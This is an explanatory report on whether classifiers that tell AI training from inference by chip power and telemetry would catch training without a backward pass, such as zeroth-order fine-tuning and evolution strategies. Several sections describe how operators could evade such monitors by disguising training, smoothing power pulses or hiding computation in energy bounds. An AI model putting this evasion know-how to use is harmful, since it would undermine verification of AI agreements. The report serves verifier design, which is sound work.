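# Testing AI workload classifiers against training algorithms they have never seen

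## Workload classifiers and the training methods they have not seen

A workload classifier is a program that labels what a computer chip is doing from measurements of the chip, such as the power it draws. The usual labels are training an AI model, running one, and work unrelated to AI. Training changes a model's parameters (or weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour) in response to data. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs and does not change the parameters. The same graphics processing unit (GPU) can switch between training and inference within seconds.

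Distinguishing training from other workloads matters because several proposals to limit AI development would limit training in particular. Researchers have built classifiers to make this distinction, but the classifiers' examples of training came mainly from jobs that use backpropagation, the standard method for decades. Some other training methods skip the computations that make backpropagation easy to recognise.

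### Why a verifier needs to tell training from inference

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how one government could check that companies, or other governments, keep to agreed rules on large training runs. This is difficult because training a beneficial model takes the same hardware as training a dangerous one, and the two differ at most in code and data. Nuclear arms control had a similar problem, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 dealt with it through inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Shavit proposes that firmware on each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, that developers keep a record of every training run so inspectors can check the snapshots against it, and that governments track who owns which chips.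 Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ operations, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

Shavit pointed out a gap in the scheme. AI chips also do climate modelling and other scientific work that the rules would exempt, and there was "no straightforward way" to tell whether a chip was running a training job or an exempt one. Until somebody found a reliable method, some chips would have to go without the logging firmware, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that their owner let inspectors monitor.

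*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies that rent out computing power act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. At the time, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which Heim and colleagues estimated would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days. The government rescinded the order in January 2025. A provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed. That maximum is the same whether the customer used the chips for one large training run, many small ones, or serving a finished model to the public. To tell these apart, the provider has to identify the kind of work the chips did, which the paper calls workload classification.

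The reliability of workload classifiers matters more if treaties depend on them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points to a proposed international agreement that would restrict or ban training above certain thresholds but leave inference free, which nobody could enforce without a way to tell the two apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to hold back their own AI programmes if they cannot trust that rivals are doing the same. It proposes six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. It places workload classification outside these six, among supplementary mechanisms it describes as less robust, so a classifier that fails on some kind of training would not necessarily cause the whole regime to fail. Such a failure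 would matter most where the stronger layers do not exist yet.

### One training step and one inference request

A backpropagation run repeats a short cycle thousands or millions of times. Each cycle starts with a forward pass, in which a batch of data goes through the network layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of parameters *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. The forward pass ends with the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The chip keeps the intermediate values *x* in memory for the backward pass, which runs from the loss back to the first layer. At each layer, the backward pass uses an error signal *g* to compute two products instead of one. The first, *W*ᵀ*g*, is the error signal for the previous layer. The second, *gx*ᵀ, is the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes for a small change in each entry of *W*. The optimizer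 then updates the parameters, in the simplest case by replacing *W* with *W* − *ηgx*ᵀ, where *η* is a small step size. Most optimizers also store running averages of past gradients, which take up more memory.

These phases show in the power draw. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded GPU power every tenth of a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model) and 405 inference runs. In the fine-tuning traces, the forward pass is a short stretch of high power, while the backward pass lasts longer and fluctuates more, which fits with its computing two matrix products for each one in the forward pass. The optimizer update does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect memory speed to limit it, which would give it a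 weaker signal than the rest of the step. In their recordings, the update was also the part of the step that made training stand out most.

In a large run, each chip computes gradients on its own share of the data, and all the chips must then exchange results before the next step can begin. They do this in lockstep, so the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls together. Large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting the electricity supply from these swings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector around this cycle, which repeats about once a second in their model of a data centre. They tested it only on simulated power traces, and they note that the meter detects a periodic schedule, "not training itself". Operators also have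 legitimate reasons to flatten the cycle, because the swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes smoothing software that removed the pulses of training entirely on a very large cluster. A verifier who relied on the pulses would have missed that run, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

An inference request starts with prefill, in which the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel. Prefill is only a forward pass, but it is heavy on arithmetic, and *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that it drives a GPU to 80–90% of its rated power. The chip then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a phase called decode. For each token it has to fetch the weights again, along with a growing store of earlier results called the key-value cache, so memory becomes the bottleneck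 and power falls to 40–60% of the rating. On a single server running a small language model, *AIMeter* (2025) measured a prefill peak nearly 90 watts above decode. A busy server handles many requests at different stages, so the two phases overlap and power follows the number of requests in progress.

Inference computes no gradients, so the chips have none to exchange, and Shavit noted that it needs far less bandwidth between chips than training does. Kimpson and colleagues model inference without any characteristic frequency, reasoning that requests join and leave the batch at every step. But Wang and colleagues found a regular period when they kept a fixed number of requests in flight, because the requests started together, finished at similar times, and were replaced together by the next group. Although this was a laboratory condition, it makes the presence or absence of periodic power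 an unreliable sign of whether a workload is training.

### How a classifier is built

The developer first chooses what to measure. Telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, costs almost nothing to collect. Rahman and Tajdari poll nine such signals once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. But the operator controls the software that reads out these signals and could use it to falsify them. A current probe that the verifier owns and clamps to the chip's power cable avoids this problem and can sample millions of times a second, but it measures only one signal, and installing it requires physical access.

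Next the developer cuts the recordings into windows, from a few seconds to a minute long, and reduces each window to a few dozen numbers called features. These include average power, how strongly the signal repeats, and how its energy spreads over different frequencies. The developer ran the workloads and so can label every window in the reference set. A learning algorithm then looks for combinations of features that separate the labels. The recent studies mostly use a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. Because no one gives the algorithm a definition of training, it picks up whatever differs between the windows labelled as training and all the others, and the developer has to investigate afterwards to find out what that was.

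The result is a function that gives each new window *x* a score *s*(*x*), and the classifier flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold *τ*. A missed detection is training that scores below *τ*, and a false alarm is permitted work that scores above it. Lowering *τ* reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, records permitted work and sets *τ* so that 5% of the recorded windows score above it. The false-alarm rate should then stay near 5% if later permitted work resembles the recordings. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which would not want to accuse its customers.

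If a provider checks 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are hidden training, with a classifier that errs 5% of the time in each direction, it will flag nine or ten of the hidden runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so roughly five alarms in six will be false. Heim and colleagues reviewed earlier classifiers that reached 95% accuracy and thought the error rate might be prohibitive, given the consequences of reporting a customer to a regulator. Those classifiers also had the easier task of telling apart AI workloads with different architectures, and their developers had run most of the workloads themselves on a handful of hardware set-ups. Heim and colleagues therefore gave the classifier a limited role in their process. The provider first verifies the customer's identity and collects a declaration of what the chips are for. Automated classification then checks the declaration, and people investigate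 when its confidence is low.

### Four kinds of novelty

No reference set contains everything that a monitored chip might run. The model may be new, and a larger network or a different architecture lengthens the training step and changes the power level. The forward pass, backward pass and update still follow one another, though, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reached 97% accuracy on models absent from its fitting data. The workload may also run on a new chip. Wang and colleagues found that newer GPUs run shorter and more regular fine-tuning steps at higher power, with steeper ramps. A verifier can adapt by recording the same workloads on the new hardware, if it can obtain some. Finally, the operator may disguise backpropagation, for instance by mixing it with other work. Disguises can sharply reduce detection, which fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case.

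There is still reason to hope that classifiers can detect disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari observe that a backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, and so uses energy that an operator can spread out but not remove by rearranging the schedule. The optimizer update is also unavoidable. Better features and longer observation ought to help classifiers detect this work.

That reasoning does not apply to a new learning algorithm. Zeroth-order methods, such as evolution strategies, estimate the direction of improvement from losses alone and have no backward pass. Forward-only rules have no backward pass either. In local learning, each block of the network learns from its own loss, and no gradient passes between blocks. A method that consists of forward passes and occasional weight updates runs mostly the same kind of computation as inference. A classifier trained on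 backpropagation might still flag such a method because of some incidental feature, or might miss it. Its accuracy on new models, chips and disguises gives little indication of which will happen, because those workloads all still used backpropagation.

Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They listed as an open technical problem that the signatures used for classification depend on the model architecture and the training algorithm, which "will likely change over time". They proposed that regulators and providers follow the state of the art and update the classifiers. That is reasonable for a method that researchers publish and many companies adopt, because the verifier can run it, record it and refit the classifier. It helps much less when a single laboratory keeps a new method private, or when an operator picks an obscure method because no verifier has recorded it. Heim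 and colleagues treated deliberate evasion as a separate problem, and suggested that less efficient algorithms might cost too much to be worth using in a run with a budget of tens of millions of dollars. This argument has some force for the largest runs but less for fine-tuning, where the budget is far smaller.

An evaluator asked to approve a workload classifier must decide how to test it against training methods that nobody has recorded and, in some cases, nobody has invented. The harder question is whether anyone can guarantee that detection will stay above a stated level for every method in a defined class, including methods no one thought to try.

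## Defining training and tracing what a classifier detects

An evaluator has to decide which runs are training before counting a classifier's missed detections. In a recent classifier study, Rahman and Tajdari labelled 867 runs as training: 180 of ordinary supervised learning, 224 that spread a model or its data across several chips, 42 of fine-tuning with small add-on matrices, and 421 disguised runs. In another, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded full fine-tuning, fine-tuning with add-on matrices, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip sums gradients over several batches before it updates. Neither study lists a zeroth-order method, an evolution strategy or a forward-only rule, all of which can train a model without a backward pass, so "training" and "contains a backward pass" seem to pick out the same runs in both reference sets. An evaluator who adds such methods has to choose between the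 two definitions.

### Three definitions of training

Under the definition by operation, a workload is training if it runs a backward pass and then an optimizer update. Anyone who can read the program can apply this definition without knowing what happened to the weights. It also suits sensors, because both operations leave traces in power and memory use.

The definition by effect counts a workload as training if the model's parameters change in response to data or reward, by whatever method. It needs some boundaries. The key-value cache changes with every prompt, but it holds intermediate results that disappear when the request ends, so only stored values that carry over to later requests should count. Loading a new model replaces every weight on the chip, but it shouldn't count because the change isn't a response to data that the chip processed. Compression is less clear, because some methods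 for storing weights in fewer bits run sample text through the model to choose the rounding, which would be training if the definition were read literally.

The definition by result counts a workload as training if it leaves the system more capable. This comes closest to what regulators worry about. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the law uses the amount of computation as a stand-in for the result. But no sensor measures capability, and capability can only be tested after the run. Oddly, the definition also excludes large training runs that fail.

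These definitions agree about ordinary backpropagation and ordinary serving. They disagree about several less ordinary workloads, all of which an evaluator could easily meet.

An engineer might test a new cluster by running full training steps on random data and then discarding the weights. This is training if we define training by the operations performed, but not if we define it by the result, because the operator keeps nothing and no model has become more capable. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings look rather similar. They loaded a fresh model for each recording and ran the workload in a loop while the probe captured five seconds, presumably with no plan to use the resulting models. Under the definition by result, many of their training recordings might not count as training. They are still good reference data, because a power trace looks the same whether or not anyone saves the weights.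 For the same reason, a verifier who needs to know whether the weights survived must use another source, such as the weight snapshots that Shavit proposed.

Add-on matrices make it unclear what counts as a parameter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the layer computes *y* = *Wx* + *BAx*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The adapter can sit in a separate file. A verifier who compared *W* before and after training would find no change, although the model's answers had changed. The sensible reading of the definition by effect is that any stored number that affects later answers is a parameter.

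Training can also happen without a training operation. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, scores the copies on a set of questions and keeps the best. All the computation except adding the noise is inference. This is not training by operation, but it is training by effect, because the scores determine which parameters are kept. It is also training by result if the winner is really better and did not just get lucky on those questions. A company that compares two finished models on a benchmark and deploys the better one also selects parameters by score, but few people would call that training. The two cases seem to differ in degree, by how many candidates there are and whether someone generated them for the purpose.

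Generating data for a later run is harder to classify. A model that writes a million worked solutions changes no parameters while doing so, and no system becomes more capable until another run trains on them. Reinforcement learning often splits the work this way, with some chips generating attempts and others computing updates. The generating chips run only inference, though they belong to a training project. Ansari cites a related concern from Pistillo and Villalobos, that a developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to produce a cheaper model that stays below a regulatory threshold. An evaluator therefore has to say whether the label applies to the chip or to the whole project.

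In prompt optimisation, a program tries thousands of wordings of a model's instructions and keeps the one that gives the best answers. The weights stay the same, so this is not training by operation, and it is training by effect only if a stored instruction counts as a parameter. It may well be training by result. A variant called prompt tuning uses backpropagation to learn a few vectors that take the place of words, so it is training by operation too. Ansari also says that best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the best, can change the risk a model poses without any training computation.

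| Workload | By operation | By effect | By result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | Training | Training | Training, if it succeeds |
| Ordinary serving | Not training | Not training | Not training |
| Updates run, then discarded | Training | Not training | Not training |
| Adapter beside frozen weights | Training | Training, if the adapter counts as parameters | Training |
| Best of many random perturbations | Not training | Training | Training |
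| Generating data for a later run | Not training | Not training | Training only if counted with the later run |
| Prompt optimisation by search | Not training | Not training, unless a stored prompt counts | Training |

### How the choice changes a test

Suppose a test has 300 runs, with 100 of ordinary backpropagation, 100 of ordinary serving and 20 of each of the five hard cases. A classifier that perfectly detects backward passes followed by updates would flag 140 of them, made up of the 100 ordinary backpropagation runs, the 20 with discarded updates and the 20 with adapters.

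The same classifier output scores differently under each definition of training. If training is defined by operation, the classifier catches all 140 training runs and raises no false alarms. If training is defined by effect, there are still 140 training runs, but they include the 20 random-perturbation runs and leave out the discarded ones. The classifier catches 120 of these (86%) and wrongly flags 20 of the other 160 runs. If training is defined by result, and data generation counts together with the later run, there are 180 training runs. The classifier catches 67% of these, and its false-alarm rate is 17%.

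The definition by effect seems the best basis for the main label. A rule against training that left out selection among random perturbations would have an obvious gap, and an evaluator who runs the test workloads knows whether the parameters changed without measuring capability afterwards. The evaluator should still record whether each run contains a backward pass, because a single detection rate would hide whether the missed runs are the ones without one.

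Recording length also matters. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, shrinking the batches where necessary so that a full cycle fit in memory. That is a reasonable way to study the update, but a real run may go longer than five seconds between updates. Rahman and Tajdari's reference set includes runs that mix training with inference. If every window takes the label of its run, some windows that contain only inference will be labeled "training", and a classifier that correctly identifies them as inference will be scored as wrong. Reporting results for whole runs alongside results for windows avoids most of this problem.

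### What each feature responds to

Once the labels are settled, the evaluator can audit the classifier by identifying which part of a training step produces each feature the classifier uses, and checking whether a system could learn without that part. A feature that comes only from backpropagation gives no reason to expect that the classifier will recognise training that doesn't use backpropagation.

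| Feature | What causes it in a training step | Does it follow from learning as such? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | The backward pass computes two matrix products for each one in the forward pass | No, only from backpropagation |
| Memory held for activations | The chip keeps each layer's input until the backward pass has used it | No, only from backpropagation |
| Power dip at the update | The chip reads and rewrites parameters, and memory speed limits the work | Partly. Changing the weights requires writing them, but the size and timing of the dip depend on the method |
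| Gradient traffic | Chips combine their gradients before the update | No, only from backpropagation across several chips |
| Periodicity | Similar steps repeat, and the chips wait for one another | No. It follows from a synchronised schedule, with or without learning |

The memory feature is hard to interpret even when the workload is backpropagation. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry records the total memory in use but not its contents, and the key-value cache also fills memory during inference. Their classifier uses the slope of memory use over time, the change in the first 30 seconds, and the time until memory use levels off. They added the last two after a disguised workload defeated an earlier version. Such features may reflect when a program reserves memory as much as what it computes.

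The power dip is the signal most plausibly tied to learning itself, because any method that changes a model's weights must write the new values somewhere. Gargiulo and Kulp built a separate rule that detects a brief, deep dip with a particular low-frequency pattern, and it caught most of the disguised adapter runs that their main classifier had missed. But the dip they describe comes from optimizers that rewrite parameters after every gradient. An adapter update is shorter because it changes fewer numbers. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 random perturbations writes new weights for every candidate, perhaps many times a minute, and the pattern could look quite different. Recordings of backpropagation can't show whether the rule would detect it.

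The evidence on gradient traffic is indirect. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognise the exchanges that multi-chip training sends over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, but none of their nine telemetry signals measures NVLink traffic. Two measure traffic over PCIe, a different connection, and the paper lists NVLink throughput among the signals that a fuller monitoring system could add. So the classifier must have picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power or utilisation while the chips wait. These effects may be quite reliable, but they need not be specific to gradients, since any program that makes chips stop and exchange results could produce them.

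Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single busy A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, the training cycle changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, or about 0.4%. This suggests that most of the periodic signal from a cluster comes from chips waiting for one another. A run that rarely synchronises its chips would therefore produce a much weaker cycle than a cluster working in lockstep, even if it used backpropagation throughout. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a training run whose widely separated machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

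The signal can also appear without training. Kimpson and colleagues found a component between 0.31 and 0.45 cycles per second in the A100's power whenever the load varied, which they attribute to the card's own power management. This effect should matter less in a large cluster, since the power controllers on different cards are not synchronized. They also expect that dedicated prefill servers and bulk jobs, such as running a model over a large test set, may have a training-like cycle.

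Another common feature is arithmetic density, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training workloads on an H100 and found that 101 of them, or 35%, fell in the range typical of training. Language models reading a prompt at full numerical precision matched training almost exactly, while models generating text stayed outside the range. They concluded that they needed features describing how the signals change over time. The test also included nine configurations that kept the forward computation of training but removed the backward pass and the update. Rahman and Tajdari counted these as non-training, which is right if the parameters never change. A method that learned from similar forward passes would do nearly the same computation but would need to be labeled training.

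### The energy argument, premise by premise

The strongest reason to expect a classifier to generalise is the energy the backward pass uses. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, because the backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass. They add that an operator cannot remove this difference without giving up weight updates, and therefore learning.

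Ordinary training takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass, because each of the two backward products, *W*ᵀ*g* and *gx*ᵀ, takes as many multiplications as the forward product *Wx*. The ratio is lower when most weights are frozen. LoRA, one of the most common kinds of fine-tuning, must still compute *W*ᵀ*g* to carry the error signal back, but it does not need *gx*ᵀ, the gradient for *W*. In the example above, with an adapter 16 wide, the total is about 2.02 times the forward pass.

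The step from computation to energy is less secure, because it assumes that an operation has a roughly fixed energy cost. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how far a verifier could rely on this. They write the total energy as

*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀

where *C*₁ is the number of declared operations, *C*₂ the number of hidden ones, *r*₁ and *r*₂ the energy per operation for each, and *E*₀ the overhead. The meter gives only *E*. The energy per operation depends on the values and number format in use, where the data sits in memory, and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these.

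They calculated from measurements on A100s that, in the worst case, a power trace could fail to rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the chip's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. It is an upper bound that real hardware may not be able to reach, but they also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. When they gave the verifier more information and more authority to restrict the operator, the bound fell to 0.059. These results concern the amount of computation rather than its type, so they do not show that a classifier would fail, but they do show that two workloads can differ threefold in operations without differing threefold in energy.

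Another gap between the energy argument and the classifier is that the argument concerns energy per token, but Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry does not count tokens. A chip drawing 600 watts could be training on few tokens or running inference on many. The threefold ratio also applies only when inference processes tokens in parallel, as training does. During decode, a chip may produce tokens far more slowly than it reads them during prefill while still drawing about half its rated power, so a generated token can take more energy than a token in a training batch. In the two-stage version of their classifier, the stage that separates training from inference drops the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed and relies on the shape and timing of the signals, so the energy argument does not explain how that stage works.

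The last premise, that the extra energy is the price of learning, is false as a general claim. It treats the backward pass and the weight update as if they were the same thing. Updating the weights is cheap, and a system can find a useful update without a backward pass. A simple zeroth-order method picks a random direction *u* with one component for every parameter, moves all the parameters *θ* a small distance *μ* along it and then the same distance the other way, and compares the losses:

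slope along *u* ≈ [*L*(*θ* + *μu*) − *L*(*θ* − *μu*)] / 2*μ*

If the slope is positive, the method moves the parameters a little in the direction −*u*, and if it is negative, in the direction *u*. Averaged over many random directions, these steps follow the gradient downhill. Each step takes two forward passes and a little extra arithmetic, so it uses about twice the energy of one forward pass on the same data. Nearly all of that energy goes into computation that also occurs in inference. The method changes the parameters in response to data, so it is training under the definition by effect.

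In defense of the energy argument, such methods may need far more forward passes. A backward pass finds the slope for every parameter at once, using about as much compute as two forward passes, while the comparison above finds the slope along only one random direction. Measuring the slope separately for each of a billion parameters would take about a billion forward passes. Methods that work in practice don't need all of those slopes, so they use much less compute than this, but how much less depends on the model, the task and the method, and can only be determined by experiment. For a large model trained from scratch, the extra compute might well be prohibitive.

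This reply supports only a weaker claim, that learning without backpropagation probably takes more total energy to reach the same result. The extra energy could discourage an operator, but it would not help a classifier that looks at 30-second windows. Each window would still look like inference, and the extra energy would appear as more inference over a longer time, which a popular product would also produce. To tell the two apart, a verifier would need an independent check on how many tokens the chip had legitimately processed.

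The distinction between resources used per step and per amount learned also matters when evaluators report the overhead of evasion. Kimpson and colleagues found that one way of disguising training from their simulated detector did not reduce training speed in tokens per second. But a 30-million-parameter model trained that way needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same loss, which an evaluator who measured only speed would have missed.

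Rahman and Tajdari speculate that energy features may become more important as classifiers improve, because operators will learn to defeat the other features. This seems plausible for disguised backpropagation. But a classifier that relied more on the energy used by the backward pass could become worse at detecting training methods that have no backward pass, even while its score on familiar training improved.

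### Probes that do not look for a backward pass

A verifier can avoid this dependence by measuring whether a chip is busy, without recognising what it is doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents four probes of this kind for cases where the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the GPU a task and times the reply, which takes longer if other work on the chip is competing for the same resources.

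The probes load different parts of the chip. One searches for a number that satisfies a condition, using a function that needs a lot of memory. Another tests the chip's general-purpose cores with a long chain of squarings that cannot be sped up by working in parallel. A matrix-multiplication task tests the specialised units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. For the memory probe, the verifier stores a large block of random data on the chip and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that requires reading it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to free up space, the answer comes late.

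None of these probes depends on a backward pass. A zeroth-order run multiplies matrices and stores weights, so it should slow the replies as other AI work does. Memory is a partial exception, because a method that does not have to store activations needs less memory and might fit beside the verifier's data where backpropagation would not. Monfared and colleagues stored 60 gigabytes of challenge data on an H100 and found that replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was off the chip. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data off the chip and visibly delayed replies, while smaller models did not.

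Because the probes are so general, they may not be able to tell training from inference at all. Rahman and Tajdari describe the work as a study of how to detect training, but the only AI workloads that Monfared and colleagues ran beside their probes were inference, and they did not compare the two. They also left thresholds and error rates for later work. Three of the probes ran continuously and used extra power, and two of these, the memory-heavy search and the squarings, noticeably slowed the model sharing the chip. The memory probe barely slowed the model but occupied much of the chip's memory. These probes would be useful for checking that a chip is idle or has as much spare capacity as its operator claims. Under a rule that allows inference and restricts training, they would have to be combined with another method.

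### Training and inference may become harder to separate

The boundary between training and inference may shift even for the methods in use today. Ansari reviewed 20 proposed hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated workload classification as deployable now where operators cooperate, but warned that it depends on training and inference keeping distinct computational signatures. That distinction may weaken, Ansari wrote, as the two "converge architecturally". Ansari gives no measurements of such a trend, and the review appeared before the tests by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp, both of which separated training from inference well on undisguised workloads.

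There are still reasons to take the warning seriously. Rahman and Tajdari's test on the H100 already showed a large overlap in arithmetic density. Changes to either training or inference could also bring the two closer together. Training looks more like inference when it spends most of its time generating attempts or running forward passes, and inference looks more like training when servers process large synchronised batches. If deployed models began to update their own weights as they served users, the same job would be both training and inference, and improving the sensor would not help the verifier decide which label to give it.

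In response, Ansari proposes supplementing controls on training computation with tests of what a model can do, which in effect adopts the definition by result for some purposes. These tests would help with prompt optimisation and best-of-n sampling, which workload classifiers have little chance of catching, but an inspector could not use them to decide which of 10,000 chips to look at today. For that, a verifier would still need a classifier. Its false-alarm rate would have to come from recent recordings of inference, because a rate measured on last year's servers could be badly wrong once serving software changes.

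## Zeroth-order fine-tuning and evolution strategies as test workloads

Zeroth-order methods have no backward pass, and researchers now use them on language models with up to 32 billion parameters, so they are an obvious test for a workload classifier. All the examples of training in the classifier studies described so far used backpropagation. The papers that introduce zeroth-order methods mostly report accuracy, memory and speed rather than power, so an evaluator has to record power themselves, after choosing among dozens of published methods.

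### The two-sided step

The previous section showed how the losses at *θ* + *μu* and *θ* − *μu* give the slope *c* along a random direction *u*. The step then moves the parameters *θ* along that direction:

new *θ* = *θ* − *ηcu*

Suppose a model has two parameters, *θ* = (1, 2), and its loss is the sum of their squares, which is 5. The program draws a random direction, say *u* = (−0.5, 1.5), and uses *μ* = 0.01. Moving forwards along *u* gives (0.995, 2.015) and a loss of 5.05025. Moving backwards gives (1.005, 1.985) and a loss of 4.95025. The losses differ by 0.1, and dividing by 2*μ* gives a slope of 5. With a step size *η* of 0.1, the update is −0.1 × 5 × (−0.5, 1.5) = (0.25, −0.75). The new parameters are (1.25, 1.25), and the loss falls from 5 to 3.125.

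The step moved the first parameter the wrong way, from 1 up to 1.25, although the loss is lowest when both parameters are zero. The two losses show only the combined effect of moving both parameters, not how much each contributed. A backward pass would have given both slopes, 2 and 4, at once. Such errors tend to cancel over many random directions.

For a language model, *L* is the loss on a batch of text. The chip doesn't need to keep each layer's input, and the program can regenerate *u* from a random seed, so a step needs little more memory than inference. But a step does have to change the weights. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) counts four writes of the full weights in a typical step: two for the perturbations, one to restore the original values and one for the update. Some versions compare a single perturbed model with the unperturbed one,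 which also takes two forward passes.

### From one direction to a population

Evolution strategies use a population of perturbed models instead of a single pair. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, begin each iteration by making *N* copies of a model and adding different random noise *εₙ* to the weights of each. They score every copy on a task and standardise the scores, so that *Zₙ* is the number of standard deviations by which copy *n* beat the average. The update adds up the noise, weighted by these scores:

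new *θ* = *θ* + (*α*/*N*) Σ *Zₙεₙ*

where *α* is the step size. If three copies score 2, 5 and 8, their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update moves the parameters towards the noise of the copy that scored 8 and away from the noise of the copy that scored 2. The middle copy has no effect.

The score can be anything a program can compute, such as the share of maths problems a copy of the model gets right. Measuring that share requires generating complete answers, so much of the run is decode. A two-sided step on a loss only processes existing text, which is closer to prefill. A test set needs both workloads because they resemble different kinds of inference.

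The copies can run on different chips. In the algorithm from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), every worker has the random seeds of all the others, so the workers exchange only their scores, and each one rebuilds the noise and computes the same update. A thousand scores of four bytes each take up 4 kilobytes, whereas a gradient for a 14-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 28 gigabytes. In the pseudocode of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, one main process computes the update and all the processes then adopt the new weights, which could mean sending the whole model between chips once per iteration.

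### From MeZO to the methods of 2026

Evolution strategies date from the 1970s, but until recently researchers applied them directly only to networks with a few million parameters. Zeroth-order training of large language models began in earnest with MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each MeZO step is two-sided and uses one random direction. Its appeal was that it needs less memory than backpropagation. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a reduction of up to 12 times, while *AGZO* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly four times. The saving depends on the model, the batch and the length of the text, so an evaluator should measure it rather than assume either figure.

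MeZO learned slowly, because one random direction gives little information about how to change billions of parameters. Several later methods restrict the search to fewer directions. LOZO, from 2025, builds each perturbation from two thin matrices, as LoRA does for an adapter. AGZO relies on the gradient of a layer's weights being a sum of products *gx*ᵀ, which means it can only point in directions that the layer's inputs *x* span. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Lin and colleagues found that the ten strongest directions among a layer's inputs usually captured almost all of the gradient. AGZO draws its random perturbations from a small space of this kind.

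Other methods test more directions in each step. GRZO gives every example in a batch its own perturbation, so a batch of 16 tests up to 16 directions in the same two forward passes. Tan and colleagues report that it averages 78.6 across nine tasks on Llama 3 8B, compared with 75.6 for MeZO. StructZO (Yang, Li and Lin, 2026) combines a small space derived from the layer inputs with 100 directions per step.

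For a test set, these differences matter less than the number of named methods suggests. Li and Ding traced 22 methods that came after MeZO and have public code, and found that 18 descend from MeZO's code, directly or through another project, and that 16 keep or modify its training code. A classifier that recognised all 16 might have learned features of one program, such as how it writes weights, and could still fail on a method written from scratch. The evaluator should record at least one run from each independent implementation and list the code base alongside the algorithm.

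### Results in post-training

Nearly all the successes on large models come from post-training, the further training of a model that already works. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on nine standard language tasks, with about 1,000 examples or fewer for each. StructZO averaged 82.9, against 76.3 for the best earlier zeroth-order method and 84.1 for Adam, a standard optimizer that uses backpropagation. On the larger OPT-30B, StructZO averaged 78.0 on four tasks, against at most 71.7 for the earlier methods. In most of these tasks the model chooses between a few labels or answers, so the results show that the method can adapt a model to a narrow job, but not whether it could teach one much more.

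Qiu and colleagues went further by applying evolution strategies to every parameter of seven models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with a population of only 30. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points on average, while the best reinforcement-learning method they tried gained 21.4 points with the same number of puzzle evaluations. The smallest model went from 0.1% to 14.4%, compared with 0.5% or less under reinforcement learning. They tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but used one group of settings for all the evolution runs, which gave reinforcement learning an advantage. The comparison covers only one kind of puzzle, with a right-or-wrong reward.

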